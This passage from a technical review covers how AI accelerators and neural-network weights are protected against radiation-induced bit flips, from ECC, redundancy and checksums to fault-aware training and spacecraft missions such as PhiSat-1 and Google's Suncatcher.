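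Reloading weights also does nothing for damage elsewhere, such as the errors in NASA's SAKURA-I test that only a power cycle cleared.

### Radiation-hardened memory

Designers can also make the memory cells harder to flip. A widely used hardened SRAM cell stores duplicate copies of each bit at linked points, so if a particle strike changes one point, the others restore it. This cell uses 12 transistors instead of the usual six, so far fewer bits fit in the same area. A particle that disturbs two points at once can still flip the bit.

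The low density of radiation-hardened memory is the main obstacle to using it for AI. Wang and colleagues cite a hardened flight computer from EnduroSat with 2 megabytes of memory and a clock speed of about 200 megahertz. A 100-megabyte model would need the memory of 50 such computers. Wang and colleagues also say commercial hardware costs roughly a tenth as much as parts made for space. Adding error-correcting codes (ECC) to commercial memory increases its size by an eighth and slows it only slightly when hardware does the decoding.

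Hardened memory makes more sense for small items that everything else depends on, such as the start-up program, the reference hashes, and the scales and biases of an INT8 model. A network with two million 8-bit weights could also barely fit.

### Using what is known about the model

ECC protects every bit equally, but flips in the low fraction bits of a weight hardly ever matter. Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020), in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, proposed protecting only the important bits and used a learning algorithm to choose them. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD, in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, measured which bits need protection in 16 models. They flipped the same bit in every value of the targeted layers at once, a much harsher test than random upsets. The lowest 4 fraction bits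 in BF16, 6 in FP16 and 15 in FP32 could go unprotected with little loss of quality. Image generators were the most sensitive. For sturdier models, the team left more bits unprotected, which cut ECC by 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. The team mostly injected faults into computed values, though, so it has less evidence about stored weights.

Protecting only some of the bits can improve speed as well as save space. *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (2025) examines an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in data-centre memory with one bit in 1,000 wrong. With the smallest code blocks tested, protecting only the exponents left 93.5 per cent of the memory's bandwidth usable, compared with 80.9 per cent when the code covered every bit. *UniCASE* (2026) varies the level of protection across the bits of a 16-bit format, to cope with up to three adjacent flips.

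Selective protection works less well for INT8, which has few unimportant bits. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, found that the sign bit accounted for 56 per cent of the damage from single bit flips and the next bit for 32 per cent. Protecting only the sign bit added 2 per cent to storage, compared with 12.5 per cent for full SECDED, but left more error.

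Other schemes store the check bits inside the weights and need no extra memory. The top two bits of an 8-bit weight between −64 and 63 are always equal, so one of them can hold a check bit instead. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) trains the model so that every group of eight weights has seven such spare bits, enough for a SECDED code. According to the review in *RangeGuard* (2026), a later method corrects two bit flips per 64 bits without retraining, but assumes 8-bit weights with a suitable distribution of values.

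*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) applies a stronger code to the top bits of the most sensitive layers and hides the check bits in the lowest bits of tolerant layers. A secret key determines where the check bits go and which weights share a code block, so an attacker can't easily flip enough bits in one block to overwhelm the code. In simulations on ten image models and ten language models, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12 per cent of bits wrong.

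That result assumes that flips hit only the protected layers and never the ones that hold the check bits, but radiation would flip bits in both. In the stronger version of the code, a block has 48 data bits and 88 check bits and can recover from 12 errors. If 12 per cent of the data bits flip, a block has about six errors on average, but if the check bits flip at the same rate, the average rises to 16, which is more than the code can correct. Random flips at JASON-2's rate would take almost 700 years to reach 12 per cent, so for spacecraft it matters more how the scheme handles a few errors spread over the whole model. The high rates are more relevant to undervolted memory and deliberate attacks.

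Ma and Bloom protect weights without check bits. They train a network so that each row of weights nearly follows a combination of 32 fixed cosine waves. At run time, the program rebuilds each row from these waves. A weight far from its rebuilt value is probably corrupt, so the program replaces it with a value predicted from the rest of the row. They tested this on six small INT8 networks that predict quantities such as house prices and engine life. A third of the simulated strikes flipped several adjacent bits.

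The self-repairing networks could run without a reload for 2.04 times as long as unprotected ones before their typical error rose by 5 per cent, compared with 1.62 times for SECDED. Self-repair slightly reduced accuracy without faults in most tasks, but it raised the error by 12 per cent in one. SECDED did better than self-repair when few bits were wrong, and when only a tenth of the simulated strikes affected more than one bit. Ma and Bloom estimate that even the most fragile unprotected network would take 1.7 years in low orbit to reach the 5 per cent limit. A device that can reload its weights once a month would therefore gain little from self-repair at this error rate.

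| Scheme | Extra storage | Other cost | Faults assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED on 64-bit words | 12.5% | small with hardware support | one flip per word corrected, two detected |
| Mubarik and colleagues | 37.5–62.5% less ECC than SECDED | about 4% more area for the split memory | one to three adjacent flips, mostly in computed values |
| Rahaman and colleagues | none | 0.41% more accelerator area | up to 12% of bits, in protected layers only |
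| Ma and Bloom | none | 2 to 2.5 times the arithmetic, special training | bursts in weights and biases, none in scales |
| Three full copies with voting | 200% | three times the arithmetic if each copy also computes | errors in one copy at a time |

### When the inputs change

Selective protection relies on engineers using test data to rank bits or layers by importance. In service, the model will receive inputs that were not in the test data, and a weight that seemed unimportant may determine the output for a rare kind of image.

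This objection is much weaker for the low fraction bits of floating-point weights, because the number format limits how much they can change a weight. Flipping all 15 unprotected bits of an FP32 weight changes it by less than 0.4 per cent, whatever the input. In BF16, the four unprotected bits can change a weight by up to 12.5 per cent, so the case for leaving them unprotected depends more on tests. Mubarik and colleagues varied the datasets, the number of samples and where they injected errors, and the number of safe bits changed by at most one. This is good evidence for the kinds of data they tried, though a stricter quality limit reduced the number of safe bits.

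Rankings of layers are less reliable. Rahaman and colleagues found that ranking layers by the size of their weights overlooked small attention layers that attackers target, so they switched to a different measure for attacks. Ruospo and colleagues found that a fault's effect varied from one photograph to the next. Even ranking bits by the damage they cause is uncertain in INT8 models. Ma and Bloom cite a study, PrioriFI, in which corrupting a higher bit was often no more damaging than corrupting a lower one, because later steps in the network masked the larger error.

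A sensible compromise is to use the ranking only to decide where to add error correction, and to protect all the weights with checksums and a golden copy. If the ranking is wrong, a harmful flip then lasts only until the next check instead of for the rest of the mission. The checksums add only 0.1 per cent to the storage, so leaving some weights out of them would save little memory.

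## Detecting and correcting errors during inference

ECC and reloads keep the stored weights correct, but errors also arise during inference in the circuits that schedule operations, multiply and add. Engineers can catch these errors by running the computation more than once or by running a check on the result that takes less computation. Only some of these methods also detect wrong weights.

### Doing the work more than once

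In duplicate-and-compare, two circuits do the same calculation and a comparator checks that the results match. A mismatch does not show which circuit was wrong, so the device has to repeat the calculation. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third circuit and a voter that takes the majority result, so the device can continue without pausing. In lockstep, two whole processors run the same program while a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. One processor often runs a cycle or two behind the other so that a brief dip in voltage doesn't cause the same error in both.

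Two copies of a circuit roughly double the chip area and power, and three copies triple them. A device can instead run each calculation twice on one circuit, which needs almost no extra hardware but halves the speed. Repetition catches transient errors but can miss permanent defects. For example, some of the faulty GPUs at ByteDance produced a wrong result every time they ran the affected calculation.

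If three copies vote on a result and each is wrong with a small probability p, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with a probability of about 3p². For p = 1/1,000, that is three in a million. If a tenth of each copy's errors instead come from a cause that affects all three, the vote fails at least 100 times in a million, over 30 times as often.

Redundant copies of a computation often use the same stored weights. Suppose three processors read an 8-bit weight from the same memory. The weight should be 3, but its sign bit has flipped, making it −125. For an input of 4, each processor computes −500 instead of 12, and the voter passes on −500 because all three results match.

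Engineers can prevent this by protecting the shared weights with ECC and checksums, or by giving each processor its own copy in a separate memory. With separate copies, a processor with a corrupted weight keeps disagreeing with the other two until it reloads the weight. It must do this before a second copy is corrupted, or the voter may no longer have a correct majority. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier designs that ECON-T, a data-compression chip for a particle detector at CERN, keeps its weights in triplicated registers that correct themselves. Triplicating the registers is practical only for very small networks.

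Comparing results bit by bit works only if all copies of the computation add their numbers in the same order. The order affects how floating-point sums are rounded, so two fault-free processors of different designs may produce results that differ in the last few bits. The comparator must then allow a small difference, and it misses errors smaller than this tolerance.

### Redundancy only where it matters

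A satellite may tolerate an occasional error when sorting images but not when calculating how to avoid a collision. Tedeschi and colleagues therefore designed Safe-NEureka, an accelerator that can switch redundancy on and off. Its 16 processing units are split into two halves. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of the input. In redundancy mode, both process the same part, one clock cycle apart, and the accelerator compares their results before writing them to memory. If the results differ, it repeats that part from the start. In both modes, triple modular redundancy (TMR) protects the controller, and error-correcting codes (ECC) protect data travelling to and from memory.

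| Compared with the unprotected design | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 5% lower | 48% lower |
| Energy efficiency | 11% lower | 53% lower |
| Chip area | 15% larger | 15% larger |

The area grows so little because the accelerator already has the second half for performance mode. Tripling the controller and adding to its logic made the controller 240 per cent larger, but it takes up only about a tenth of the accelerator.

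The team simulated the design gate by gate and injected 100,000 faults in each test. The unprotected accelerator gave a wrong result in 6.5 to 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 per cent for Safe-NEureka in redundancy mode. The remaining wrong results came from faults in the voters and ECC circuits themselves. The team has completed a chip layout but reports no beam test.

Tedeschi and colleagues' hardware recovery method repeats one part of a layer, which takes 150 clock cycles, or 0.3 microseconds, for a simple layer with 64 input channels. Restarting the whole layer in software halves the accelerator's speed at 2,000 faults per second, while the hardware method halves it only at a million. Neither rate is realistic in orbit, since the worst solar storm they cite causes 0.01 upsets per bit per day, or about one every eight seconds in the accelerator's 128-kilobyte memory.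 The shorter, more predictable delay is therefore a better reason to choose hardware recovery than its speed at high fault rates.

Safe-NEureka sends the same weights to both halves, so if a weight is wrong in memory and the ECC does not detect it, both halves produce the same wrong result.

Engineers can also duplicate only the most sensitive circuits. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, simulated over two million faults for each of three models on a small commercial accelerator. They duplicated the unit that manages data flow and the one that decodes weights, and hardened the one-bit storage cells in two other units. This increased the area by 38 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for full lockstep. By their calculation, the design met the strictest failure target for car electronics,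 assuming that ECC or parity bits already protected the memory.

Each unit's sensitivity depended on the model the accelerator ran. A unit that needed little protection with one model could be among the more sensitive units with another, so Tyagi and colleagues warn against choosing protection based on tests of only a few applications.

### Checksums on matrix arithmetic

Inference consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which a device can check without repeating all of it. Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). Let A be a matrix of inputs, with one input per row, and B a matrix of weights. Each entry of the product Y = AB is a sum over k:

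Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ

Adding up column j of the product and changing the order of the sums gives

Σᵢ Yᵢⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ Aᵢₖ) Bₖⱼ

The expression in brackets is the sum of column k of A. The column sums of AB therefore equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. By the same argument, the row sums of AB equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. The device computes both sides of each equation separately, and a difference means an error occurred.

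If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) and B has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the correct product AB has rows (2, 7) and (6, 6). Multiplying the column sums of A, (4, 3), by B gives the product's expected column sums, (8, 13). Multiplying A by the row sums of B, (3, 3), gives the product's expected row sums, (9, 12). A flipped bit could turn the 7 into 23.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
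| Row 1 | 2 | 23 | 25 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Column sum | 8 | 29 | | |
| Expected | 8 | 13 | | |

Row 1 and column 2 are both too large by 16. The error is therefore where they cross, and subtracting 16 restores the 7.

For a matrix with m rows of inputs, the column check adds one row of multiplications, which increases the work by 1/m, or 6.25 per cent for 16 rows. The check covers the registers that accumulate the 32-bit sums, which Jonckers and colleagues found to be the most vulnerable in their simulated accelerator. Bit flips in these registers changed the answer of a simple three-layer digit classifier in up to about 25 per cent of cases. Jonckers and colleagues recommend a low-overhead check of this kind, with recomputation when it fails.

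An 8-bit accelerator accepts only inputs from −128 to 127, and a checksum that adds 16 such numbers may fall outside that range. *TR-ABFT* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers two solutions for accelerators in spacecraft. One splits the checksum into smaller pieces. The other keeps only the checksum's remainder after division by 239, which fits into 8 bits. Remainders follow the same rules of addition and multiplication as the original numbers, so the check still works, but it misses any error that is a multiple of 239.

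A single flipped bit changes a result by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239. Two flipped bits d positions apart change it by a power of two times either 2ᵈ + 1 or 2ᵈ − 1, and 239 divides neither for any d up to 31. A check with divisor 255 would miss some pairs of flips eight positions apart, because 2⁸ − 1 is 255.

TR-ABFT runs on the accelerator's existing circuits and adds 6.37 to 24.61 per cent to the computation on a 16 × 16 array, depending on the model and the method. The lowest figure is close to the 6.25 per cent that one extra row in 16 would add. Hua and colleagues tested it on an image classifier and two object detectors. The scheme is designed to detect errors, so the device still needs a way to correct them.

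Checksums are better at detecting errors than at locating them. Two equal errors in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1 change the row and column sums exactly as the same errors in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 2 would. Such ambiguity is likely to be common, because the beam tests of TPUs found whole rectangles of wrong values. When it occurs, repeating the calculation is safer than correcting the result. *ApproxABFT*, a 2023 paper on neural networks in strong radiation, notes that frequent recovery takes a lot of computation and explores ignoring deviations too small to matter.

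The identity also holds only for linear steps. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) uses checksums for the matrix products and value-range limits for the non-linear functions between them. In *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025), Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos instead use a single checksum for a whole attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates words or image patches to each other. Their circuit adds 5.3 per cent to the accelerator's area and less than 1.9 per cent to its energy use.

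### Why the checksum must come from clean weights

Suppose the arithmetic is correct but the last weight in B has flipped from 3 to 7 in memory. The product has rows (2, 15) and (6, 10), and its column sums are (8, 25). The device computes the expected sums by multiplying (4, 3) by the same corrupted B, which also gives (8, 25), so the check passes. The check misses any error in the weights in this way, because the identity holds for every matrix B, including a corrupted one.

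The row check can detect the error if the row sums of B come from the clean weights. The developer calculates these sums, (3, 3), before the device leaves the factory, so the expected row sums of the product are still (9, 12). The actual row sums are (17, 16), so the check detects the error. If the device had recalculated the row sums of B from its corrupted weights, it would have got (3, 7), and the check would have missed the error.

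A layer with 1,000 × 1,000 8-bit weights needs 1,000 such sums, which add 0.4 per cent to its storage if each takes 32 bits. The sums also need protection, and Ma and Bloom point out that unprotected checksums are a weakness of the method. The check still misses changes that cancel within a row of B, such as one weight rising by 4 and its neighbour in that row falling by 4. It also misses a wrong weight while the input it multiplies is zero, but the error then has no effect on the product.

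ABFT can detect errors in stored weights if its checksums were computed from clean weights, but not if the device computes them from its working copy. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes ABFT as unsuitable for errors in stored parameters because it protects operations, which is right only in the second case. Another option is to check the weights as the accelerator reads them. Rahaman and colleagues do this with check bits hidden inside the weights, and their checker raised no false alarms in a fault-free test on 100 images.

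| Method | Transient error in arithmetic | Permanent defect in one circuit | Wrong weight in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition on the same circuit | detects | may miss | misses |
| Two circuits, shared weights | detects | detects | misses |
| Three circuits, shared weights | corrects | corrects | misses |
| Three circuits, separate weights | corrects | corrects | corrects if one copy is wrong |
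| Checksum from the working weights | detects | detects | misses |
| Checksum from clean weights | detects | detects | detects |

The table assumes that only one thing is wrong at a time and, for the checksums, that errors don't cancel out.

For language models, the two checks also differ in how much computation they add. When the model writes text for a single user, it processes one word at a time, so A has only one row. The column sums of A are then the row itself, so the column check repeats the whole multiplication. The row check adds only one column to a weight matrix that usually has thousands. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that checksums also require extra memory accesses, and memory speed already limits most language models. The paper proposes checking only selected layers, which prevented most of the loss in accuracy with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer.

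Using algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) on commercial chips still poses practical problems. In 2022, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory planned a four-month project to protect an image classifier with ABFT on a Qualcomm Snapdragon, a chip family best known for its use in phones. One aim, according to the project summary, was to ensure that the extra check data survived Qualcomm's optimisation software.

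Designers who control the hardware have more freedom. Cora, Vacca and colleagues built RePAIR, a platform for aircraft and spacecraft with a TPU-like accelerator on a reconfigurable chip. Its testing mode adds a checksum that takes three extra clock cycles per matrix multiplication, and its plain mode has no overhead. In *Strix*, Guan and colleagues (2026) give each part of an accelerator a safeguard suited to its most common failures, and report that inference takes 4% longer.

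### Limiting the range of values

Range restriction is simpler than a checksum. Before deployment, engineers run the model on many ordinary inputs and record the smallest and largest values in each layer. In service, the device replaces any value outside these limits, usually with the nearest limit or with zero. Two well-known versions are Ranger, which adds limits to selected layers, and FT-ClipAct, which builds them into the activation functions.

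Limiting values to their normal range works well for the enormous values that come from a flipped exponent bit. If a layer's values normally lie between 0 and 12 and a corrupted weight produces a value of 10³⁸, the device reduces it to 12. The result is still wrong, but by no more than 12, and the other values in the layer can often outweigh an error of that size. The check takes one or two comparisons per value. NaN needs a separate test because greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so a simple limit may let it through.

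Range restriction protects 8-bit integers much less than floating-point values. Developers choose the scale so that normal values fill most of the range from −128 to 127, so a value that wrongly changes from 3 to 100 is still within the limits. Hong and colleagues found that capping AlexNet's activations made its floating-point weights far less vulnerable, but a range check gave no protection against CoarseHammer's attack on 8-bit models.

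Some designs check integers for other signs of error. In a small signed number, for example, the sign bit and the next bit are normally equal, so a mismatch suggests a bit flip. Tedeschi and colleagues object that such rules depend on the data and the number format.

Limits can also do harm when a rare but genuine input produces values larger than any the engineers recorded, because the device will cut them down. Ma and Bloom add that limits suit classifiers better than models that predict a quantity. A classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score, but in a model that estimates distance, a large internal value may correctly reflect a large distance.

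Replacing a value also hides evidence of an error. If a corrupted weight caused the error, that weight stays in memory and affects the next input too. Li and colleagues proposed using the limits to detect errors instead. A device can do both by replacing the value, recording the event and checking its weights if such events become frequent.

### Training for faults

Fault-aware training, which injects errors while a model trains, needs no extra memory or time during inference. Cano-Páez and colleagues note that training takes more energy, the model may be less accurate when no faults occur, and developers can't apply the method to a model they have already trained and validated. Because the model is still vulnerable to large changes in high-order bits, fault-aware training complements error correction but doesn't replace it.

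The faults in service will never exactly match those in training. To test how much this matters, Ma and Bloom trained networks while setting blocks of inputs or weights to zero or reversing the signs of blocks of weights, then tested them with bursts of flipped bits in 8-bit weights. Making the training faults more like the test faults changed their measure of the extra error by only 3.3 per cent. Training with faults that only roughly resemble the real ones can therefore protect a model, at least if it is a small network that predicts quantities.

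Repairing weights during inference provided much of the protection in that study. Switching on the repair in the same trained networks reduced the extra error by roughly another 23 per cent.

### A second network that looks for errors

A supervising network uses the main model's output to estimate whether a fault has made that output wrong. ESupNNet, the version by Cano-Páez and colleagues, takes the main model's scores for all classes as input. In one of their examples, a flipped bit made a digit classifier misclassify a 5 as a 7. For real 7s, the score for 6 is normally the lowest, but in the faulty result it was among the highest. The supervising network learns many such patterns from examples.

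In one study, researchers trained supervising networks for five image classifiers, using single bit flips in weights and biases. The supervisors added 0.3 to 1.1 per cent to the number of parameters and required no changes to the main models. They missed 4.6 to 8.6 per cent of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 2.6 to 12 per cent of the correct ones.

These rates overstate how reliable the supervisor's alarms would be in service, where wrong answers due to faults are rare. Suppose faults cause one wrong answer per 1,000 images, and a device processes a million images with MobileNetV3, the model that had the most false alarms. The supervisor would flag about 915 of the 1,000 wrong answers but also about 120,000 correct ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

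Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and repeating the inference after an alarm. At 30 images a second, false alarms would make the device do this more than three times a second. A corrupted weight affects every later image, so the device could instead wait until the share of flagged images rises, but it would then react more slowly and miss transient errors. The tests also left out images that the undamaged model got wrong, and a supervisor might flag many of those too.

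The team then flipped many bits at once, which the supervisors had not been trained on. With one wrong bit in a million, the combined accuracy of the model and its supervisor fell by 4 to 16 percentage points for four of the models but rose by 18 for ResNet-50. The rise makes sense only if the measure counts a wrong answer as a success when the supervisor flags it. In that case, heavy damage can be easier to handle than light damage because it distorts the scores more obviously.

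When one bit in 10,000 was wrong, accuracy fell to zero for EfficientNetV2 and by 2 to 13 points for the other models. The team attributes such drops to zero to outputs that were all NaN or infinite, which a simple filter can detect. The results still differ too much between models to predict how well a supervisor would work on a new model.

### Checks outside the model

A device can test itself by storing a few images with the scores that the undamaged model gives them, periodically running the model on one of them, and comparing the new scores with the stored ones. Comparing all the scores detects more faults than comparing only the predicted class, because many faults change the scores without changing the class. One test a second adds about 3 per cent to the work of a model that processes 30 images a second. This test could have exposed the fault that caused the 39 wrong answers in Kraków,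 if it had run while the fault was present.

Tests with known inputs reveal lasting faults, but not a transient error that affects only the image before or after the test. They can also miss a corrupted weight that doesn't change the output for the test images, or a defective circuit that fails only for certain values. Using several varied test images catches more of these faults, but not all of them.

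Plausibility limits check a model's output against knowledge about the world rather than knowledge about the model. If a car's camera system, running at 30 frames a second, places the vehicle ahead 40 metres further away than in the previous frame, that vehicle would have to be pulling away from the car at over 4,000 kilometres an hour. The system can reject the result without knowing its cause, so the limits also catch mistakes made by a model that is working as trained. They take little computation, but they miss errors that look reasonable, such as a distance that is wrong by two metres.

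After detecting an error, the device needs something safe to do while it reloads the model or restarts. A satellite that uses a model to delete cloudy pictures can keep every picture until the model works again. A drone can hover or land using a simple controller that doesn't need the camera. The backup must not depend on the same weights, memory or accelerator as the model, or one fault could disable both. It should also be simple enough to test thoroughly. False alarms also matter, because each one replaces a working model with a less capable backup.

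A system can also run two different calculations continuously in parallel. *Software–Hardware Co-Designed Fault-Tolerance and Optimization for a Spaceborne CNN FPGA Accelerator* describes a satellite accelerator with two dissimilar branches, a component that evaluates the confidence of the results, and triple modular redundancy (TMR) for the control logic. The accelerator classifies an image with VGG-16, a large older model, in 137 milliseconds, and the paper reports that accuracy remained high under injected faults.

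The watchdog in most embedded computers is a timer that restarts the system unless the program resets it regularly, so it doesn't detect wrong answers from a program that keeps running normally. When Tedeschi and colleagues injected faults into an unprotected controller, most of the faults that had a visible effect caused wrong results rather than a hang. For example, a corrupted counter made the accelerator finish a loop early and skip part of the work. Engineers can make the watchdog more useful by letting the program reset it only after computing the correct scores for a known test image.

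## Spacecraft: engineering practice and qualification rules

Spacecraft designers can run a model on a processor built to withstand radiation or on a much faster commercial one that will occasionally malfunction. They usually compromise by including both. A radiation-hardened computer steers the craft, manages its power and communicates with the ground, while a commercial accelerator runs the model and restarts if it fails.

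### Hardened processors and commercial accelerators

Chipmakers harden a processor by using larger or duplicated storage cells, and sometimes by building its transistors on an insulating layer, which blocks the path that latch-up current would take. These chips sell in small numbers, so they are expensive and new designs are rare. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts hardened chips several manufacturing generations behind commercial ones and rules them out for large AI systems in orbit because of their cost. But it also notes that SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, which number in the thousands, use hardened versions of two chips, a small control processor from STMicroelectronics and AMD's reconfigurable Versal.

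Commercial chips differ widely in how much accumulated radiation dose they survive. The Myriad 2, an Intel vision chip that has flown in orbit, withstands about half the dose that comparable radiation-hardened parts can. Slater and colleagues expected NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer for edge devices, to last at most two years in low Earth orbit. Google's much larger Trillium TPU outlasted a simulated five-year mission. Nobody designed these chips for space, so engineers have to test each one to find out how long it will last.

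The survey *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that designers should choose between hardened and commercial hardware for each function, not for the spacecraft as a whole. Some functions need hardened hardware, but others can use a commercial accelerator if the rest of the system contains its errors and checks its results.

### A payload that can restart

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which first flew in 2021, used a commercial Snapdragon processor, of a type made for phones, to navigate by camera. Two automotive microcontrollers, one active and one in reserve, kept the helicopter stable. A radiation-tolerant FPGA controlled the power and could switch between the two microcontrollers in flight. Ingenuity's navigation did not use a neural network, but the same division of work suits a satellite with an AI accelerator.

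On such a satellite, the hardened computer controls the accelerator's power. To begin a task, it turns on the accelerator, which loads the weights and checks their hashes. The hardened computer then sends a test image with known scores. If the accelerator's scores match, the hardened computer sends the real images and repeats the test from time to time. The accelerator can return labels or positions but can't command the thrusters, and the hardened computer rejects any message with the wrong length or an impossible value.

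When a test fails or the accelerator stops responding, the hardened computer tries the mildest remedy first. It orders a reload of the weights, then a restart of the program, then a reboot, and finally it cuts the power. The last step is necessary because some faults in the beam tests of the Kraków board and the SAKURA-I card cleared only after a power cycle.

Restarts do little harm if the work can wait. At the rates Google measured, the computer that hosts a Trillium chip would crash about 0.7 times a year in orbit. If each restart took ten minutes, the satellite would lose about seven minutes of computing a year, plus any unfinished work. For long jobs, *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends checkpoints, which are saved intermediate results from which the program can resume. But a checkpoint saved after a silent error preserves the error, so the program should check its state before saving.

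#### Latch-up protection

A current limiter cuts the power if a chip suddenly draws too much current, which ends a latch-up before it burns the circuit. This works well for a small chip with a steady current. An accelerator that uses 200 watts at 0.8 volts draws 250 amperes, and the current may swing by tens of amperes as the workload changes. A latched circuit that draws an extra half ampere would not trip the limiter, but it could still overheat a tiny area of the chip. Engineers can put separate limiters on supply lines with steadier currents and compare the idle current with a reference value at each start. Switching the chip off regularly ends any latch-up the limiter missed.

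#### Shielding

Google's estimate of 150 rad a year assumes shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. That much aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre and stops protons of up to about 50 MeV. Stopping 200 MeV protons would take about 12 centimetres, or 330 kilograms per square metre, and many cosmic rays have far more energy than that. Shielding therefore extends a chip's life by reducing the dose, but it is a poor way to prevent bit flips.

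#### Changing the protection along the orbit

*AI Infrastructure in Space* also suggests that software adjust its scrubbing, checkpoints and redundancy to the risk at each point of the orbit. Suppose a satellite spends 5 per cent of its time in the region over the South Atlantic where the radiation belt dips, and gets half its upsets there. Its upset rate there is then 19 times the rate elsewhere. If the satellite pauses its accelerator during each crossing, it loses 5 per cent of its computing time and avoids half the errors. If the memory stays on, the weights in it remain exposed, so the satellite should check or reload them before resuming computation.

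### What a wrong answer costs

How much protection a model needs depends on what the spacecraft does with its answers.

| Task | Result of a silent error | Time to correct it | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding cloudy images | a clear picture lost | until the satellite deletes the picture | keep small previews of deleted pictures |
| Detecting anomalies on board | a missed fault or a needless shutdown | seconds to days | keep fixed limits on temperature and voltage |
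| Navigation by camera | a manoeuvre from the wrong position | seconds near another object, hours elsewhere | compare with the predicted position |
| Collision avoidance | a collision or wasted fuel | usually days | repeat the calculation on another computer |

For cloud detection, hardware errors are usually a minor problem compared with the model's own mistakes. A model that is 95 per cent accurate misjudges 500 of 10,000 pictures a day. If each picture takes a second, Google's estimate of one silent error per three million inferences implies about one extra mistake every 300 days. But a corrupted weight might make the model label every picture as cloudy until the model is reloaded. To guard against that, the satellite can keep all its pictures when the share labelled cloudy suddenly jumps.

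An anomaly-detection model reads temperatures, voltages and other spacecraft measurements and reports unusual patterns. If it runs on the hardware it monitors, one fault can both cause a problem and keep the model from detecting it. A false alarm can also stop the craft's normal work if it triggers safe mode, in which the craft points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. Designers can limit both risks by letting the model send warnings to the ground while simple fixed limits trigger any automatic response.

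Navigation errors are easy to catch in open orbit, where the craft's motion is predictable. A camera-based position estimate 40 kilometres from the predicted position is almost certainly wrong. During docking, an error of half a metre may matter, and the craft has only seconds to detect it. A restart that would be harmless during image sorting could cause a collision at this stage, so the hardened computer needs a way to back the craft away without the camera.

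Satellite operators usually get collision warnings days in advance, which leaves time to check a proposed manoeuvre on another computer or on the ground. Google's long-term plan for a data centre made of satellites would leave much less time. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* describes an example cluster of 81 satellites, with neighbours about 100 to 200 metres apart, and proposes a machine-learning flight-control model to keep them from colliding. If a wrong output pushed one satellite towards its neighbour at 0.1 metres per second, the satellite would cover 100 metres in about 17 minutes (ignoring the curvature of the orbits). A conventional program on separate hardware could check each command before the thrusters fire.

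### PhiSat-1, Starcloud and Suncatcher

ESA, the European Space Agency, launched PhiSat-1 in September 2020 to try out AI on a small Earth-observation satellite. Its camera recorded each scene in dozens of colour bands, and a neural network on a Myriad 2 chip identified pictures too cloudy to be worth sending. A wrong answer could lead to the loss of a picture but not of the satellite. The mission showed that an unhardened commercial chip could do useful inference in orbit, but it didn't provide a rate of silent corruption.

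In 2025, Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. PhiSat-1 had run a neural network in space five years earlier, though Information Age's *Pings in space* calls Starcloud the first company to put AI into space. The H100 ran Google's Gemma language model and, according to *Space-CIM* (2026), was also used to train nanoGPT, a small language model. Training in orbit is a harder test than running a trained model, because errors can end up in the saved weights. Neither account reports how many errors occurred.

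Google's first Suncatcher satellite reached orbit on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Google built it with Planet, an Earth-imaging company that plans to use the same basic spacecraft for its Owl mission. The satellite carries four TPUs but generates only about a kilowatt, so it runs one chip at a time for about 20 minutes, according to Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*. Information Age gives 15 minutes and attributes the limit to heat.

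After about three weeks of start-up checks, the team sent a prompt to Gemma 4, the language model on board, and received a haiku. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls this the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit. The response shows that the chip, the software and the radio link survived the launch and work together, but it is weak evidence that every calculation was right, because an error could have replaced one suitable word with another. A stricter test would compare the model's scores for each word with those from an identical run on the ground.

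Radiation tests were still to come when Google announced the haiku, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026). That month, Google researchers again published their estimate of one silent error per three million inferences, in the journal *Joule*. Clubic's *Un satellite, une IA et un poème* notes that the estimate is still based on the proton tests done on the ground.

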